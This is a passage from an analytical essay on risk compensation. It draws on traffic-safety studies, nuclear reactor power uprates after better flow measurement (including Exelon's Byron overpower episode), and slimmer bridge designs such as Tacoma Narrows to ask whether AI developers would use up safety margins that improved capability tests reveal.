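An earlier Swedish experiment had the opposite result. *Snow Pole Mounted Roadside Reflectors* (Swedish National Road Administration, 1976) reported that accidents were significantly less common where snow poles carried reflectors, especially on wide roads with limits of 90 km/h or more. The difference also appeared in daylight, when reflectors are of little use, so part of it may have had another cause. Still, both experiments found better results on better roads. That fits Rasmussen's point about recovery, since a driver who makes a mistake on a wide road has more room to correct it.

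Drivers used up only part of the safety gain from street lighting. In a Norwegian study that Vrolix describes, researchers recorded the speed of more than 270,000 vehicles before and after new lights went up. Drivers went faster and reported being less alert, but the lights improved safety far more than these changes reduced it. A review of many such studies found that lighting a dark road cut fatal accidents at night by 64 percent on average, although about a fifth of the estimates showed an increase in accidents.

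Of two other studies in Vrolix's review, one found no safety gain and the other found a loss. In the 1990s, Ward and Wilde improved drivers' view of the track at a railway crossing without barriers and compared that crossing with an unchanged one. Drivers approached the improved crossing faster, and the researchers found no net benefit. They improved only one crossing, though, and inferred its safety from how people drove. In Israel, engineers added a flashing green phase to traffic lights to warn drivers that amber was coming. Crashes increased, apparently because some drivers used the warning to speed up and get through in time.

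One of the anti-lock brake studies behind Rasmussen's remark followed taxi drivers in Munich. The taxis were identical except that only some had anti-lock brakes. The brakes worked as designed, but the company's accident record did not improve. Taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents, though the difference was small enough to be chance. Their drivers went faster, turned more sharply and kept to their lanes less accurately.

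Evans and Graham studied data from all 50 American states from 1975 to 1987 and found that seat belt laws cut deaths among car occupants by about 8 percent. This was in line with engineers' predictions, and they rejected Wilde's theory of complete compensation. They did find signs of a partial offset. In states where police could enforce the law only after stopping a driver for something else, deaths rose by 8.7 percent among pedestrians and 14.3 percent among cyclists. In an earlier study of vehicle safety standards, Crandall and Graham had also found some added danger to people outside cars, but far too little to outweigh the lives saved inside them.

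Results for bicycle helmets are also mixed. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) had volunteers wear an eye tracker mounted on either a helmet or a baseball cap. Those who wore the helmet took more risks in a laboratory task where it could not protect them. But *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, an Israeli study, cites research in which helmets had no effect on cyclists' speed, and a meta-analysis that found fewer injuries and little evidence of harm.

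People therefore do compensate for safety improvements, but often only partly, and the evidence contradicts Wilde's claim that compensation is always complete. In the worked example, sharper measurement raised risk only if a developer used more than about 70 percent of its slack. Drivers have sometimes compensated too little to cancel an improvement's benefit and sometimes more than enough, so whether sharper measurement lowers risk for developers depends on their circumstances.

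### When people compensate

In a lecture published in 2000, James Hedlund, a specialist in injury prevention, asked when people "use up" added safety and when they keep it. He named four conditions and suggested, as a rule of thumb, that people are unlikely to compensate if any one is missing. The table applies these conditions to an AI developer when a better test shows that it has slack.

| Condition | People are unlikely to compensate if | The developer's case |
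|---|---|---|
| Visibility | they do not notice the change | Its own staff ran the test, and the result is a number |
| Effect | the change does not affect them | A reading below the threshold can spare it the cost and delay of stronger safeguards |
| Motivation | they have no reason to act differently | A better or earlier model brings in money and helps it against competitors |
| Control | others tightly control what they do | It usually writes its own safety framework and can amend it |

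The first three conditions clearly hold. A better capability test shows a developer how much further it can safely go, whereas a seat belt gives a driver no new information about what speed is safe. Rune Elvik, a traffic researcher, thinks people are more likely to compensate when they had already changed their behaviour because of the danger. Drivers who slowed down because a road was narrow will speed up when engineers widen it. By the same reasoning, a developer that kept its distance from a danger threshold because its test was poor would move closer when the test improves.

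Control is the condition a developer or government could most easily change. A fixed reserve, like m in the margin formula, would provide that control if outsiders could check that the developer maintains the reserve.

These are rules of thumb for road users, and a company differs from a driver in ways that could matter. A driver speeds up without thinking about it, whereas a company decides in meetings, often with staff whose job is to object, and leaves records that others can examine. The company can therefore choose to keep part of the slack, but its managers can also calculate the cost of doing so.

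### What would count against the model

Critics object that theories of this kind can explain any result, so no result could prove them wrong. Masliah (2018), in *Risk Compensation*, repeats a version of the objection that Elvik made against Wilde. If the number of accidents stays the same after a safety measure, a defender of the theory can say that the target level of risk has not changed, and if the number falls, that the target must have changed.

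Rasmussen's model has the same weakness. After an accident, investigators can nearly always find that someone had tried to save money and that a safeguard had lapsed. Without an accident, a supporter of the model can say that the organisation has not reached the boundary yet. Rasmussen himself complained that after any accident it is easy to find somebody who had broken a rule, because people routinely break rules in ordinary work. Cost pressure is just as common. His examples come from organisations that had disasters, and he does not compare them with similar organisations that faced the same pressure and had none.

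A fair test of the model would have to measure the pressure and the margin before anyone knows the outcome. It would count against the model if organisations under heavy pressure kept their margins for many years without any counter-pressure, or if those under light pressure lost their margins as fast as those under heavy pressure. Elvik's more specific predictions are easier to check. One is that people compensate more for devices that prevent accidents than for devices that only make them less severe. Several studies that Vrolix reviews support this prediction, although others found riskier driving after the introduction of airbags, which do not prevent crashes.

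Measuring a margin over time is hard in software. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen*, explains that many useful signals, such as where a team's effort goes, are shares of a whole. When one share rises, others must fall, so a harmless change of priorities can look like growing risk. Software also changes so fast that a monitoring scheme can go out of date before any of the rare failures that would show whether it worked.

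AI developers could provide a reasonably clear test of the premise that pressure on organisations uses up their slack. Before a better evaluation comes into use, an outside observer would record how far below the threshold a developer keeps its models and calculate how much slack the new evaluation will create. The observer would measure the distance again a year or two later. For developers under strong commercial pressure, the premise would be wrong if they had kept most of the old distance and right if they had moved up to the new permitted reading, even if no accident had happened by then.

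## Nuclear reactors that raised their power after better flow measurement

From 1974, American nuclear operators had to include a 2 percent allowance in their safety analyses for errors in measuring a reactor's power. In the late 1990s, better flow meters made most of that allowance unnecessary, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began letting operators use the unneeded part to run their reactors at higher power. The NRC publishes a list of the increases it has approved, so outsiders can see how much of the allowance operators have used.

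### How operators measure a reactor's power

Operators calculate a reactor's heat output from the feedwater, the water that pumps send in to replace the steam going to the turbine:

power = flow of feedwater × heat absorbed per kilogram

Temperature and pressure readings show how much heat each kilogram of water absorbs. If 2,000 kg of water flow in every second and each kilogram absorbs 1.8 megajoules, the reactor is producing 3,600 megawatts of heat, and the plant turns about a third of that into electricity. A 1 percent error in the measured flow causes a 1 percent error in the calculated power.

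The traditional flow meter is a venturi, a narrow section of pipe where the water speeds up and its pressure drops. The size of the drop indicates the flow rate. *Power Uprates Through Ultrasonic Feed Water Flow Measurement* (Fathimani, Marko and colleagues, 2007) explains that corrosion products build up in the narrow section and make the meter read too high. Operators then overestimate the reactor's heat output and run it below its limit, which errs on the side of safety but reduces the plant's output.

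An ultrasonic meter made by Caldon measures flow by timing pulses of sound as they cross the moving water. Fathimani and colleagues, one of whom worked for the manufacturer, put its accuracy at better than 0.28 percent. Hitachi evaluated this type of meter at a new Japanese reactor and found an uncertainty of 0.3 percent in the reactor's power.

### The rule change of 2000

The 2 percent allowance comes from a rule about emergency cooling. If a large pipe breaks and a reactor loses its cooling water, the emergency system has to keep the fuel from overheating. For the standard analysis, eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50* still requires operators by default to assume that the reactor was running at 102 percent of its licensed power when the pipe broke. In the margin formula, the limit is 102 percent and the margin is 2 percentage points.

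The Comanche Peak plant in Texas had bought a Caldon meter, and in 1999 the NRC exempted it from the full 2 percent margin. Other operators wanted the same exemption, so the NRC changed the rule for all of them in *Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models* (2000). An operator can now assume less than 102 percent of its licensed power if it shows that its measurement error is smaller than 2 percent. If the error is 0.3 percent, it can apply to raise its licensed power by up to 1.7 percent. The industry calls this measurement uncertainty recapture. In *Guidance on the Content of Measurement Uncertainty Recapture Power Uprate Applications* (2002), the NRC told operators to expect a decision in six to eight months.

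The NRC raised the limit for each of the two reactors at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania from 3,951 to 4,016 megawatts of heat (Ennis, 2017, *Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station, Units 2 and 3*). An analysis at 102 percent of the old limit covers each reactor up to 4,030 megawatts, so the margin between the analyzed power and the permitted power shrank from 79 megawatts to 14.

Before it could allow this, the NRC had to work out what the 2 percent was for. The 1974 rule said it was for "such uncertainties as instrumentation error", which suggests that it was also meant to cover other uncertainties. The NRC searched the records but found no explanation of the figure. A draft from April 1973 mentioned only instrumentation error, and it was unclear when or why the wording had changed. The NRC also asked the public whether the margin might cover anything else. Only Caldon and the Nuclear Energy Institute,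 an industry group, addressed its list of questions. Neither named anything else, but both stood to gain from the change. The NRC concluded that the whole margin was for measurement error and reworded the rule accordingly.

The Commission's better argument was that the analysis contains other cautious assumptions. For example, operators must add 20 percent to the standard estimate of the heat fuel gives off after shutdown, and must assume the most damaging single failure of the emergency equipment. Later experiments suggested that such assumptions overstate the peak temperature of the fuel's metal casing by hundreds of degrees Fahrenheit. Raising power by 1 percent increases that temperature by only about 15 degrees, so a 1.7 percent increase adds about 26.

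The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety supported the change in *Revision of Appendix K* (2000), but wanted guidance on what an uncertainty of "x%" meant. It asked, for instance, whether operators should be 95 percent confident that the error was smaller than x, a choice that sets z in the margin formula.

Supporters also claimed that the change would make reactors safer. According to Fathimani and colleagues, they persuaded the NRC by arguing that a more accurate meter makes a reactor less likely to exceed the analysed power, even if it runs at a higher level. By the margin formula, this is true only if the operator leaves part of the slack unused. In its reply to the Nuclear Energy Institute, the NRC cautioned that a lower chance of exceeding the limit does not necessarily make a plant safer, because running at higher power may reduce other safety margins, though probably only slightly.

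### How many operators used the slack

Operators could keep the full 2 percent margin instead of raising power, or use the slack in other ways, such as relaxing the required flow from the emergency pumps. An operator that wanted more power had to apply for a licence change. Travers (1999) also explained in *Revision of Part 50, Appendix K* that if the new meter broke down, the plant would have to go back to the larger uncertainty of its other instruments and might have to reduce power.

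Most operators chose to raise power. NRC's *Approved Applications for Power Uprates*, last updated in May 2025, shows such increases for 73 of the just over 100 reactors that have run in the United States since the rule changed. The first was Comanche Peak 2 in September 1999, and the latest was Millstone 3 in November 2021. The NRC had given 33 approvals by the end of 2003. The list does not show why the remaining operators held back. Some may have wanted to keep the margin, while others may have had turbines that could not use the extra steam or reactors that were about to close.

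The money explains much of this. Fathimani and colleagues report that the projects paid for themselves in one to two years.

### Moving the set point

Refineries, paper mills and other plants that run continuously have long used the same approach. Engineers first reduce the variation in a process, then move its set point, the value the controls aim for, closer to the limit. Some call this "squeeze and shift".

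Suppose a factory dries a product that it sells by weight and that may contain at most 10 percent water. If the water content has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and the factory wants to stay two standard deviations below the maximum, it has to aim for 8 percent. Better controls that reduce the standard deviation to 0.4 points let it aim for 9.2 percent. It then gets about 1.3 percent more product from the same dry material and spends less on fuel.

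The factory would gain little from better controls if it left the set point at 8 percent, so managers often approve them because they already plan to move it. Many reactor operators likewise bought a flow meter because they already planned to raise their power.

However, the factory's product actually becomes more uniform, while a new flow meter changes only what the operators know about the reactor. If the meter is wrong, moving the set point takes the reactor closer to its limit, or past it, without anyone noticing.

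Exelon's *An AMAG Analogy* (2004), written to train the power company's staff, illustrates this with two engineers who drive to work. The speed limit is 65 mph and their speedometers are accurate to within 5 mph, so they drive at 60. They then buy devices accurate to within 1 mph and drive at 64. One of them keeps overtaking the other although both devices show the same speed, and eventually a policeman stops him for doing 67.

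### Byron and Braidwood

Exelon used this story because much the same thing had happened at Byron and Braidwood, two of its power stations in Illinois. Each has two reactors, and all four share the same design. In 1999 the company installed ultrasonic meters called Crossflow, which AMAG made and Westinghouse sold.

NRC's *Overpower Issues with Ultrasonic Flow Measurement* (2004) explains that Exelon used the meters at these plants to correct its venturis and recover the output lost to fouling. Exelon was not using the new rule there. Of the 30 American reactors with Crossflow meters, 17 used them this way and 13 used them to claim part of the 2 percent. The NRC had reviewed the calculations for the 13 but not the installations at the 17.

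A Crossflow meter measures how long eddies in the water take to pass between two ultrasonic beams. At Byron and Braidwood, noise from plant equipment contaminated the signal. Where the noise made the eddies seem slower than they were, the calculated flow was too low, and so was the calculated power. When operators then raised the calculated power to 100 percent, the reactor's actual power was above 100 percent.

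The first sign of trouble came in 1999, before Byron had begun to use the meters, when test results implied that each Byron reactor could gain 12 megawatts more than its twin at Braidwood. Nobody could explain why. Braidwood raised its power that June, but Byron waited. An outside engineering firm advised that raising power based on the meters seemed "imprudent without better data". At a meeting in January 2000, four technical staff voted against using the meters, but the majority went ahead because nobody had found anything wrong with the technology. The later presentation to senior executives left out the objections.

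Byron began using the Crossflow meters in May 2000. A month later, an engineer at Braidwood pointed out that the other instruments showed the Byron reactors running about 1.36 percent higher than Braidwood's, while the Crossflow meters showed all four nearly equal. Either the new meters were wrong, or many other instruments were wrong in the same direction and by about the same amount.

In February 2002, two engineers from another part of the company also concluded that Byron was probably running above its indicated power. The head of the site stopped using the meters' corrections, which reduced each reactor's output by about 23 megawatts of electricity. Five days later, the company's fuel department reported that it could neither confirm nor refute the meters' results with its own data, and the corrections were restored. A year after that, Exelon formally told the NRC that Byron 1 was within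 its limit.

The NRC had learned of the doubts in late 2002 and kept asking questions. During 2003 Exelon fitted an extra meter to the pipe that feeds all four of a reactor's feedwater lines. The total flow measured there did not match the sum of the flows measured in the four lines, and in late August Westinghouse told Byron that the readings were unreliable. Byron reduced power the same day. NRC's *Event Notification Report for September 1, 2003* (2003) gives Byron's estimate that its two reactors might have exceeded their power limits by 1.5 and 0.6 percent.

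Both estimates were too low. *Leading Edge Flow Measurement (LEFM) OpE search info* (King, 2006) quotes the NRC's eventual finding that the reactors had run above their limits for periods between May 2000 and August 2003, reaching 102.62 percent at Byron 1, an excess of 94 megawatts of heat, and 101.88 percent at Byron 2. In *INPO Classifies Overpower Condition as Significant*, Crane (2004) told Exelon's employees that both Braidwood reactors had also exceeded their limits.

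The NRC rated the violation at Byron as of very low safety significance because the casing around the fuel was not damaged. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, called the error at Byron 1 a "significant event", its term for something that could appreciably reduce safety or reliability. The two ratings are compatible because the NRC considered the lack of damage, while the institute considered what such an error might lead to.

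This is a real case of the unnoticed bias in the worked example. The NRC had approved the Crossflow design as capable of an uncertainty of 0.5 percent or less, but the error at Byron 1 reached five times that. These plants had not used any of their 2 percent allowance, so it absorbed most of the error, and other cautious assumptions covered the rest. If a plant had already raised its power by 1.4 percent under the new rule, the same error would have put it at about 104 percent of its old limit.

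The dispute also shows how the burden of proof can shift. The original margin protected the plant unless someone showed it was unnecessary, but once the new meters were in use, Exelon relied on them unless someone could show they were wrong. For three years its engineers could show that the readings made no sense, but they could not find the cause, and the company never reduced power for more than a few days over the unexplained difference.

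### Fort Calhoun and the withdrawal of the meter

Fort Calhoun in Nebraska applied under the new rule. In January 2004 the NRC allowed it to raise its power from 1,500 to 1,524 megawatts of heat, based on the same type of meter. Westinghouse then warned the operator that the meter might not be accurate enough. According to the NRC, the operator asked in May to return to its old limit, before it had used the new one, and the regulator agreed within a week.

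Crossflow meters had led to excess power at six plants by June 2007, according to NRC's *SRXB Hot Topics* (2007), an internal staff note. The staff admitted that their reviews in 2000 had not adequately addressed how water moves in the pipes. In September 2007, the NRC announced that it had suspended its approval of Crossflow (NRC, 2007). Fathimani and colleagues count 21 excess-power events, including some with an older Caldon meter that, like Crossflow, sat outside the pipe. The NRC reaffirmed its approval of Caldon's newer meters, whose sensors touch the water.

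The NRC therefore continued to let operators use the margin gained from better measurement, but became stricter about which measurements counted. In February 2014 it also let all four reactors at Byron and Braidwood raise their power by 1.6 percent under the rule.

### The steam dryer at Quad Cities

Even a perfect flow meter would not have prevented the damage at Quad Cities, another Exelon plant in Illinois. In December 2001 the NRC allowed each of the plant's two reactors to raise its power by 17.8 percent, from 2,511 to 2,957 megawatts of heat. This increase was about ten times as large as any based on flow measurement, and it relied on new analyses of the whole plant.

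A steam dryer is a large metal structure at the top of a boiling water reactor that removes droplets from the steam before it reaches the turbine. Quad Cities 2 started running at the higher power in March 2002. In June, a cover plate on its dryer broke loose and steam swept pieces of the dryer down the main steam line, according to an NRC notice to other operators. Exelon repaired the dryer, but the steam began carrying too much moisture again in May 2003. Inspectors found a badly cracked hood, broken braces and three cracked tie bars (NRC, 2003). NRC's *Summary of Telephone Conference with Exelon* (2004) describes further cracks in March 2004, after about eight more months at the higher power.

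*Quad Cities Unit 2 Main Steam Line Acoustic Source Identification*, a paper by Exelon engineers, traces the vibration to sound waves from the short pipes that connect the steam line to its relief and safety valves. Steam rushing past the mouths of these pipes made them resonate, much as a bottle hums when someone blows across its top. This kind of resonance can build up suddenly once the flow reaches the right speed, so years of good performance at lower power did not rule it out.

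Engineers had thought about the faster steam, but a speaker at a 2004 hearing of the NRC's advisory committee recalled that the concern had mostly been corrosion, and much less vibration and cracking. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Snap, Crackle, Pop* (2004) includes a statement in which Exelon blamed the industry's lack of experience with this kind of failure. The Union, an American group that often criticises the nuclear industry, called the power increase an experiment.

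This was an unmodelled failure, and larger power increases leave more room for such failures. It is weak evidence against increases of 1.7 percent, which change the steam flow very little. John Hosler of the Electric Power Research Institute argued in Nuclear Engineering International's *Upgrading & Uprating* (2010) that steam dryer problems do not always come from power increases. But Exelon took the connection seriously enough at Quad Cities 2 to keep the reactor at its old power until it had replaced the dryer and the NRC had agreed.

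### Differences between a reactor and an AI model

The reactor case supports the premise that companies use spare safety margin to increase output when they can. Most American operators did so voluntarily, and many bought the meter for that purpose. The case gives much less support to the conclusion that risk rises. The NRC judged that the remaining safety margins were far larger than the one operators used, and even the errors at Byron and Braidwood caused no damage. Having an exact limit also helped, because once Exelon accepted that the meters were wrong, nobody had to argue about whether 102.62 percent was too much. Byron reduced power the same day.

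AI developers can calculate and cross-check much less than reactor engineers can. A reactor's power is a physical quantity, and engineers can calculate in advance how hot the fuel will get at a given power. They can also check the power in several independent ways. At Byron, they compared the meter readings with the plant's electrical output, the rate at which it used fuel, and an identical plant elsewhere.

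Reactor operators also answer to an outside regulator. Exelon's engineers repeatedly warned of a problem, but the extra tests that settled the matter came after months of questions from the NRC. Unlike many AI developers, a reactor operator needs approval to change its own limit. Fort Calhoun had to apply even to lower its limit.

When the NRC gave up 26 degrees of margin, it could cite hundreds more elsewhere in the analysis. An AI developer that reduces its margin for measurement error may have other safeguards, but it usually cannot say how much error they would compensate for.

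Exelon also had time to find the fault and correct it on the same machine, because a reactor runs for decades. This took more than three years, even though Exelon had four identical reactors to compare and several engineers who suspected the fault. An AI developer with a biased test would probably have released several more capable models in that time, each closer to the threshold than its test results showed.

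## How better calculation led to slimmer structures

Reactor operators used better measurements to get more power from the same machine. Structural engineers usually save material instead, because they can build a bridge with less steel if they can calculate the forces in it more exactly. Engineers had been making such savings for several decades when the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in 1940. They have also slimmed down many structures that never gave trouble, so the question is what went wrong at Tacoma.

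### The factor of safety

A factor of safety is the load a structure can carry divided by the greatest load its designers expect. A beam that would break at 30 tonnes and has to carry at most 15 has a factor of 2. In the 1860s, a German railway engineer recommended that factor for parts under tension, according to Hansson.

A single safety factor has to cover errors in theory and construction as well as uncertain loads and materials. If a new theory removes one source of error, an engineer can't tell from the factor how much to reduce it.

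Even the allowance for weak materials is hard to set. Hansson notes that several statistical curves often fit the test data on a material about equally well. The curves are similar for ordinary pieces of steel but can differ greatly for very weak ones, which matter most for safety.

### What deflection theory changed

The deck of a suspension bridge hangs from cables. A heavy truck pulls the cables down where it stands, so older bridges had deep steel frames, called stiffening trusses, along the deck to spread the load. The older method of calculation assumed that the cables kept their shape under traffic. Deflection theory, which the Austrian engineer Josef Melan worked out, allowed for their movement and showed that a tightly stretched cable does much of the stiffening itself. The pull in the cables is roughly

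H = w × L² / (8 × f)

where w is the weight of the bridge per foot, L the span and f the sag of the cables. The greater H is, the harder it is for traffic to bend the deck, and the less truss the bridge needs.

*Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940* (Griggs, 2022) traces the theory's effect on American bridges. The Williamsburg Bridge of 1903, the last major one designed by the older method, had trusses 40 feet deep. Leon Moisseiff, who brought the theory to America, used trusses 25 feet deep on the Manhattan Bridge of 1909. The George Washington Bridge opened in 1931 with no stiffening truss. The other dimensions below come from *1940 Narrows Bridge*, a history by the Washington State Department of Transportation (WSDOT).

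| Bridge | Opened | Main span | Width | Depth of truss or girder | Span ÷ depth | Span ÷ width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| George Washington | 1931 | 3,500 ft | 106 ft | no truss | – | 33 |
| Golden Gate | 1937 | 4,200 ft | 90 ft | 25 ft | 168 | 47 |
| Bronx-Whitestone | 1939 | 2,300 ft | 74 ft | 11 ft | 209 | 31 |
| Tacoma Narrows | 1940 | 2,800 ft | 39 ft | 8 ft | 350 | 72 |

The first design for Tacoma, by the state engineer Clark Eldridge, was just as wide but had a span of 2,600 feet and trusses 25 feet deep. He put the cost at $11 million. Moisseiff offered to do it for $7 million, with solid girders 8 feet deep in place of the trusses. He also lengthened the span and reduced the sag from 260 to 232 feet. By the formula, those two changes raise the pull in the cables by 30 percent for a deck of the same weight.

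Three engineers reviewed the design in August 1938. They had no time to check the stresses, but wrote that deflection theory had "proven beyond doubt" that only drivers' comfort limited how narrow a bridge could be. They thought the span could safely be even longer, and cited the George Washington Bridge as proof that a truss was unnecessary. Another reviewer, T. L. Condon, urged the state to consider a wider deck, but the state kept Moisseiff's dimensions.

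The comparison with the George Washington Bridge was misleading. According to Brady, in *The 30 year failure cycle*, that bridge weighed 31,000 pounds per foot and Tacoma less than 6,000. Tacoma looked comparable because it had only two lanes and carried so little traffic that its own weight still accounted for about six sevenths of the stress in the cables. That was the proportion that mattered in the theory, but carrying less traffic does not reduce the wind a bridge has to withstand.

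### Why a strong bridge fell

The deck rippled in the wind even during construction, and drivers came to enjoy the ride. Eldridge told a newspaper that the design allowed the centre of the bridge to rise and fall 10 feet with the temperature, so a four-foot bounce was within "a large factor of safety". Meanwhile Frederick Farquharson, an engineer at the University of Washington, tested a 54-foot model in a wind tunnel and recommended rounded edges to deflect the wind. The state had ordered the steel for these edges when a 42-mile-per-hour wind brought the bridge down on 7 November 1940.

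That morning the deck was rising and falling 38 times a minute. Then it began to twist instead, 12 times a minute and up to 45 degrees each way. About an hour later, most of the main span fell into the water.

The federal government appointed three engineers to investigate. Their report, *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff, 1941), found that the bridge could safely resist "all static forces, including wind, usually considered" in such designs. Griggs (2022), who reprints their conclusions, notes that Ammann had often worked with Moisseiff, which may have made the board kinder to him. Still, the finding is plausible, because designers had treated wind as a steady sideways push and the bridge was strong enough for that.

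The bridge failed because the wind kept adding energy to the deck's own movement. *Self-oscillation* (2011) distinguishes this from resonance, in which an outside force happens to push at the right rhythm. In self-oscillation, the source of energy can be steady because the movement sets the timing of the pushes. If each cycle adds more energy than friction removes, the movement grows.

Extra strength does little to protect a bridge against twisting that keeps growing. If each twist is 2 percent larger than the one before, and the bridge twists 12 times a minute, the movement doubles in about three minutes. A bridge that could survive twice as much twisting would therefore last only about three minutes longer. It needs more stiffness, more damping or a different shape, and a factor of safety calculated for steady loads does not measure any of these.

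Researchers still dispute the details. In *Torsional instability in suspension bridges*, Arioli and Gazzola (2015) review theories based on swirling air, flutter and other effects, and find that none has won general acceptance. One theory was that swirls of air shed from the deck caused the twisting, but these would have formed about once a second, while the deck twisted once every five seconds. Based on their own model, Arioli and Gazzola suggest that large vertical waves can turn into twisting because of how the cables and deck interact. According to Griggs, supporters of the rival theories agree that the bridge's length, shallowness, narrowness and light weight contributed.

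Wind destroyed or badly damaged ten suspension bridges between 1818 and 1889, and Buonopane and Billington (1993), in *Theory and History of Suspension Bridge Design from 1823 to 1940*, conclude that this experience was a main reason engineers adopted the stiffening truss. By the 1930s, leading designers thought that trusses were there mainly to deal with traffic, as WSDOT's *Lessons from the failure of a great machine* explains. Deflection theory correctly showed that traffic required much less truss. Designers had forgotten that the truss was also meant to protect against wind, and when they cut it back, they removed that protection too.

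Engineers still use the theory, but they analyze the wind separately. The replacement bridge, which opened in 1950, has trusses 33 feet deep and still carries traffic.

### Sibly and Walker's pattern

In 1977 the British engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker published a study of 143 structural accidents. Brady describes the bridge failures in which they saw a common pattern:

| Failure | Type of bridge | What the designers had underrated |
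|---|---|---|
| Dee, 1847 | Iron girders with tie rods | Sideways twisting and buckling of the girders |
| Tay, 1879 | Truss | Wind |
| Quebec, 1907 | Cantilever | Buckling of parts under compression |
| Tacoma Narrows, 1940 | Suspension | Wind-driven oscillation |
| Milford Haven and West Gate, 1970 | Steel box girder | Buckling of plates, due to small distortions and stresses from welding |

In their account, each type of bridge started with cautious designs in which some effect was too small to matter. Success encouraged engineers to build larger or lighter versions, and they gradually forgot the limits of the original method. Eventually the neglected effect became large enough to destroy a bridge. There were usually warnings. Before the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed, several suspension bridges had moved in the wind, and the Thousand Islands Bridge had oscillated dangerously.

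The failures came 32, 28, 33 and 30 years apart. Sibly and Walker suggested, only as "a point for discussion", that this might be how long it takes one generation of engineers to lose touch with the next. In 1993 Henry Petroski, an American engineer and historian, extended the idea by predicting that a major failure around 2000 would probably involve a cable-stayed bridge, in which straight cables run from the towers to the deck.

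No such bridge collapsed. In American Scientist (2004), Petroski instead proposed two footbridges, the Passerelle Solferino in Paris and the Millennium Bridge in London, which both had to close soon after opening because they swayed sideways under pedestrians. Designers had allowed for the downward force of footsteps but not the small sideways force, and people who felt the sway fell into step with it and made it worse. When a motorway bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, Petroski told Discover that it "might still be in the range", but he later excluded it because the cause was undersized steel plates.

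The 30-year cycle is very weak evidence because it consists of only four intervals between accidents picked from a much longer list. The wind destroyed the Niagara-Clifton Bridge in 1889, which does not fit the cycle. Petroski's original prediction failed, and he rescued it by changing the type of bridge it applied to and counting a closure as a failure.

The explanation is more convincing than the cycle, and the footbridges support it. But Sibly and Walker started from failures, so their cases can't show how often engineers extended a design successfully. Some of the cases also fit the explanation badly. By Petroski's account, no span of the Tay Bridge was longer than spans engineers had already built, and the head of the inquiry called the bridge badly designed, built and maintained. Of the failures in the table, only Tacoma clearly involved a more exact theory that led to a slimmer structure.

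### Codes with a target for reliability

Since the late 1970s, building codes have increasingly replaced the single factor of safety with several partial factors, one for each main source of uncertainty. In simplified form, a design passes if

load × load factor ≤ strength / material factor

where the load is a cautiously high value and the strength a cautiously low one. Suppose a code multiplies a structure's own weight by 1.2, because engineers can calculate it well, and the weight of people and goods by 1.6. A floor that carries 80 tonnes of its own weight and 20 tonnes of people must then be strong enough for 128 tonnes. If the proportions are reversed, the figure is 152. An old code with a single factor of 1.5 would have required 150 for both, so the new one makes the first floor slimmer and the second slightly stronger.

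Code writers choose the factors to reach a target reliability, expressed as an index that works like z in the margin formula. An index of 3.8 corresponds to a 7 in 100,000 chance of failure. Teichgräber and colleagues explain that the target is usually the average reliability of structures under the previous code, on the assumption that society accepts it. Because engineers fixed the target first, they could use a more exact method to spread safety more evenly without lowering the average. This works as long as designers keep the models for which the code writers chose the factors. With the more exact wind model described earlier, the calculated risk of failure rose about fourfold.

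It is hard to tell from observed collapses whether such changes altered the real danger. If 10,000 structures each have a 7 in 100,000 chance of failing in 50 years, the expected number of failures in that time is 0.7. Even if a new method doubled the danger, that number would rise only to 1.4. Heavier traffic, better steel and more inspection would easily hide the difference.

The calculated probabilities also leave out gross mistakes, which cause many of the actual collapses. Blockley studied 23 major accidents in *Analysis of Structural Failures* (1977) and found that human error was the main cause. The engineer Scheer found hardly any collapse that more detailed calculation could have prevented (quoted in happypontist's 2010 review of his book *Failed Bridges*). Thorburn and MacArthur argue that adjusting partial factors mostly affects cost and everyday performance, and that too much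 attention to them hides the greater danger of gross error.

Trimming a safety margin by a few percent does little harm if collapses come from mistakes large enough to bring the structure down anyway. But a wide margin absorbs smaller mistakes, which rarely appear in studies of collapses because the structures stay up.

### Load tests on old bridges

An old bridge often has a weight limit because a calculation suggests it is too weak for modern trucks. Engineers can check this by putting heavy vehicles on the bridge and measuring how far it bends. Many bridges turn out to be stronger than calculated, for instance because the deck helps the girders carry the load. The owner can then raise or remove the limit.

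Suppose engineers calculate that a bridge would fail at 60 tonnes, with a standard deviation of 15. If they accept a 5 percent chance that the bridge is weaker than its limit, they must set the limit at about 35 tonnes. They then load the bridge in steps, watching for damage, and it carries 50 tonnes without any. They can now raise the limit to 40 tonnes and still have a factor of safety of at least 1.25. The bridge can carry heavier trucks than before, with less danger from overloading.

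This is good evidence that better measurement can increase both performance and safety. The test works so well because it measures the bridge itself, including the effects of any bad welds and of anything the theory got wrong. But rusted bearings can make a bridge seem stiffer under a moderate load and then slip under a heavier one, so engineers should not assume the extra stiffness will last. The test also doesn't show how the bridge will withstand years of corrosion, a flood or the wind.

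### The range in which a theory has been tested

A slimmer design is much safer if it stays within the range in which engineers have tested the theory behind it. The tested bridge stays within the range of loads it has already carried, while the Tacoma Narrows Bridge went far beyond the proportions of any earlier large suspension bridge. Similarly, the small power increases at reactors stayed within the tested range, but the large one at Quad Cities went beyond it, and steam shook a dryer to pieces.

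It can be hard to tell whether a design is within that range. Moisseiff's reviewers knew that the bridge was unusually narrow, but they compared it with others by the share of cable stress that came from its own weight, and by that measure it was quite ordinary. They needed to compare weight, width and resistance to twisting, but they would have known this only if they had understood the danger they overlooked.

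AI developers face this problem with nearly every new model, since they usually build it to do more than the last one. A model might score only slightly higher than its predecessor on a test of biological knowledge and still be the first that can work unsupervised for days. Measuring the score more precisely would not show whether a given score still indicates the same level of danger.

Cable-stayed bridges suggest that engineers can build beyond the tested range without disaster if they respond to warnings. Petroski, writing for the American steel construction institute AISC (2006), says early designers meant such bridges for spans of up to 1,200 feet. By the 1990s spans were approaching 3,000 feet, and many of the cables shook in wind and rain. Engineers tied cables together and fitted dampers, which often made the bridges less attractive. Petroski worried that these repairs had made designers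 overconfident, because they still did not fully understand the vibration. But the designers had treated the vibration as a sign that their calculations were missing something, whereas Eldridge had used calculations to explain away the bouncing at Tacoma.

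## How AI danger thresholds are designed and where they hold a margin

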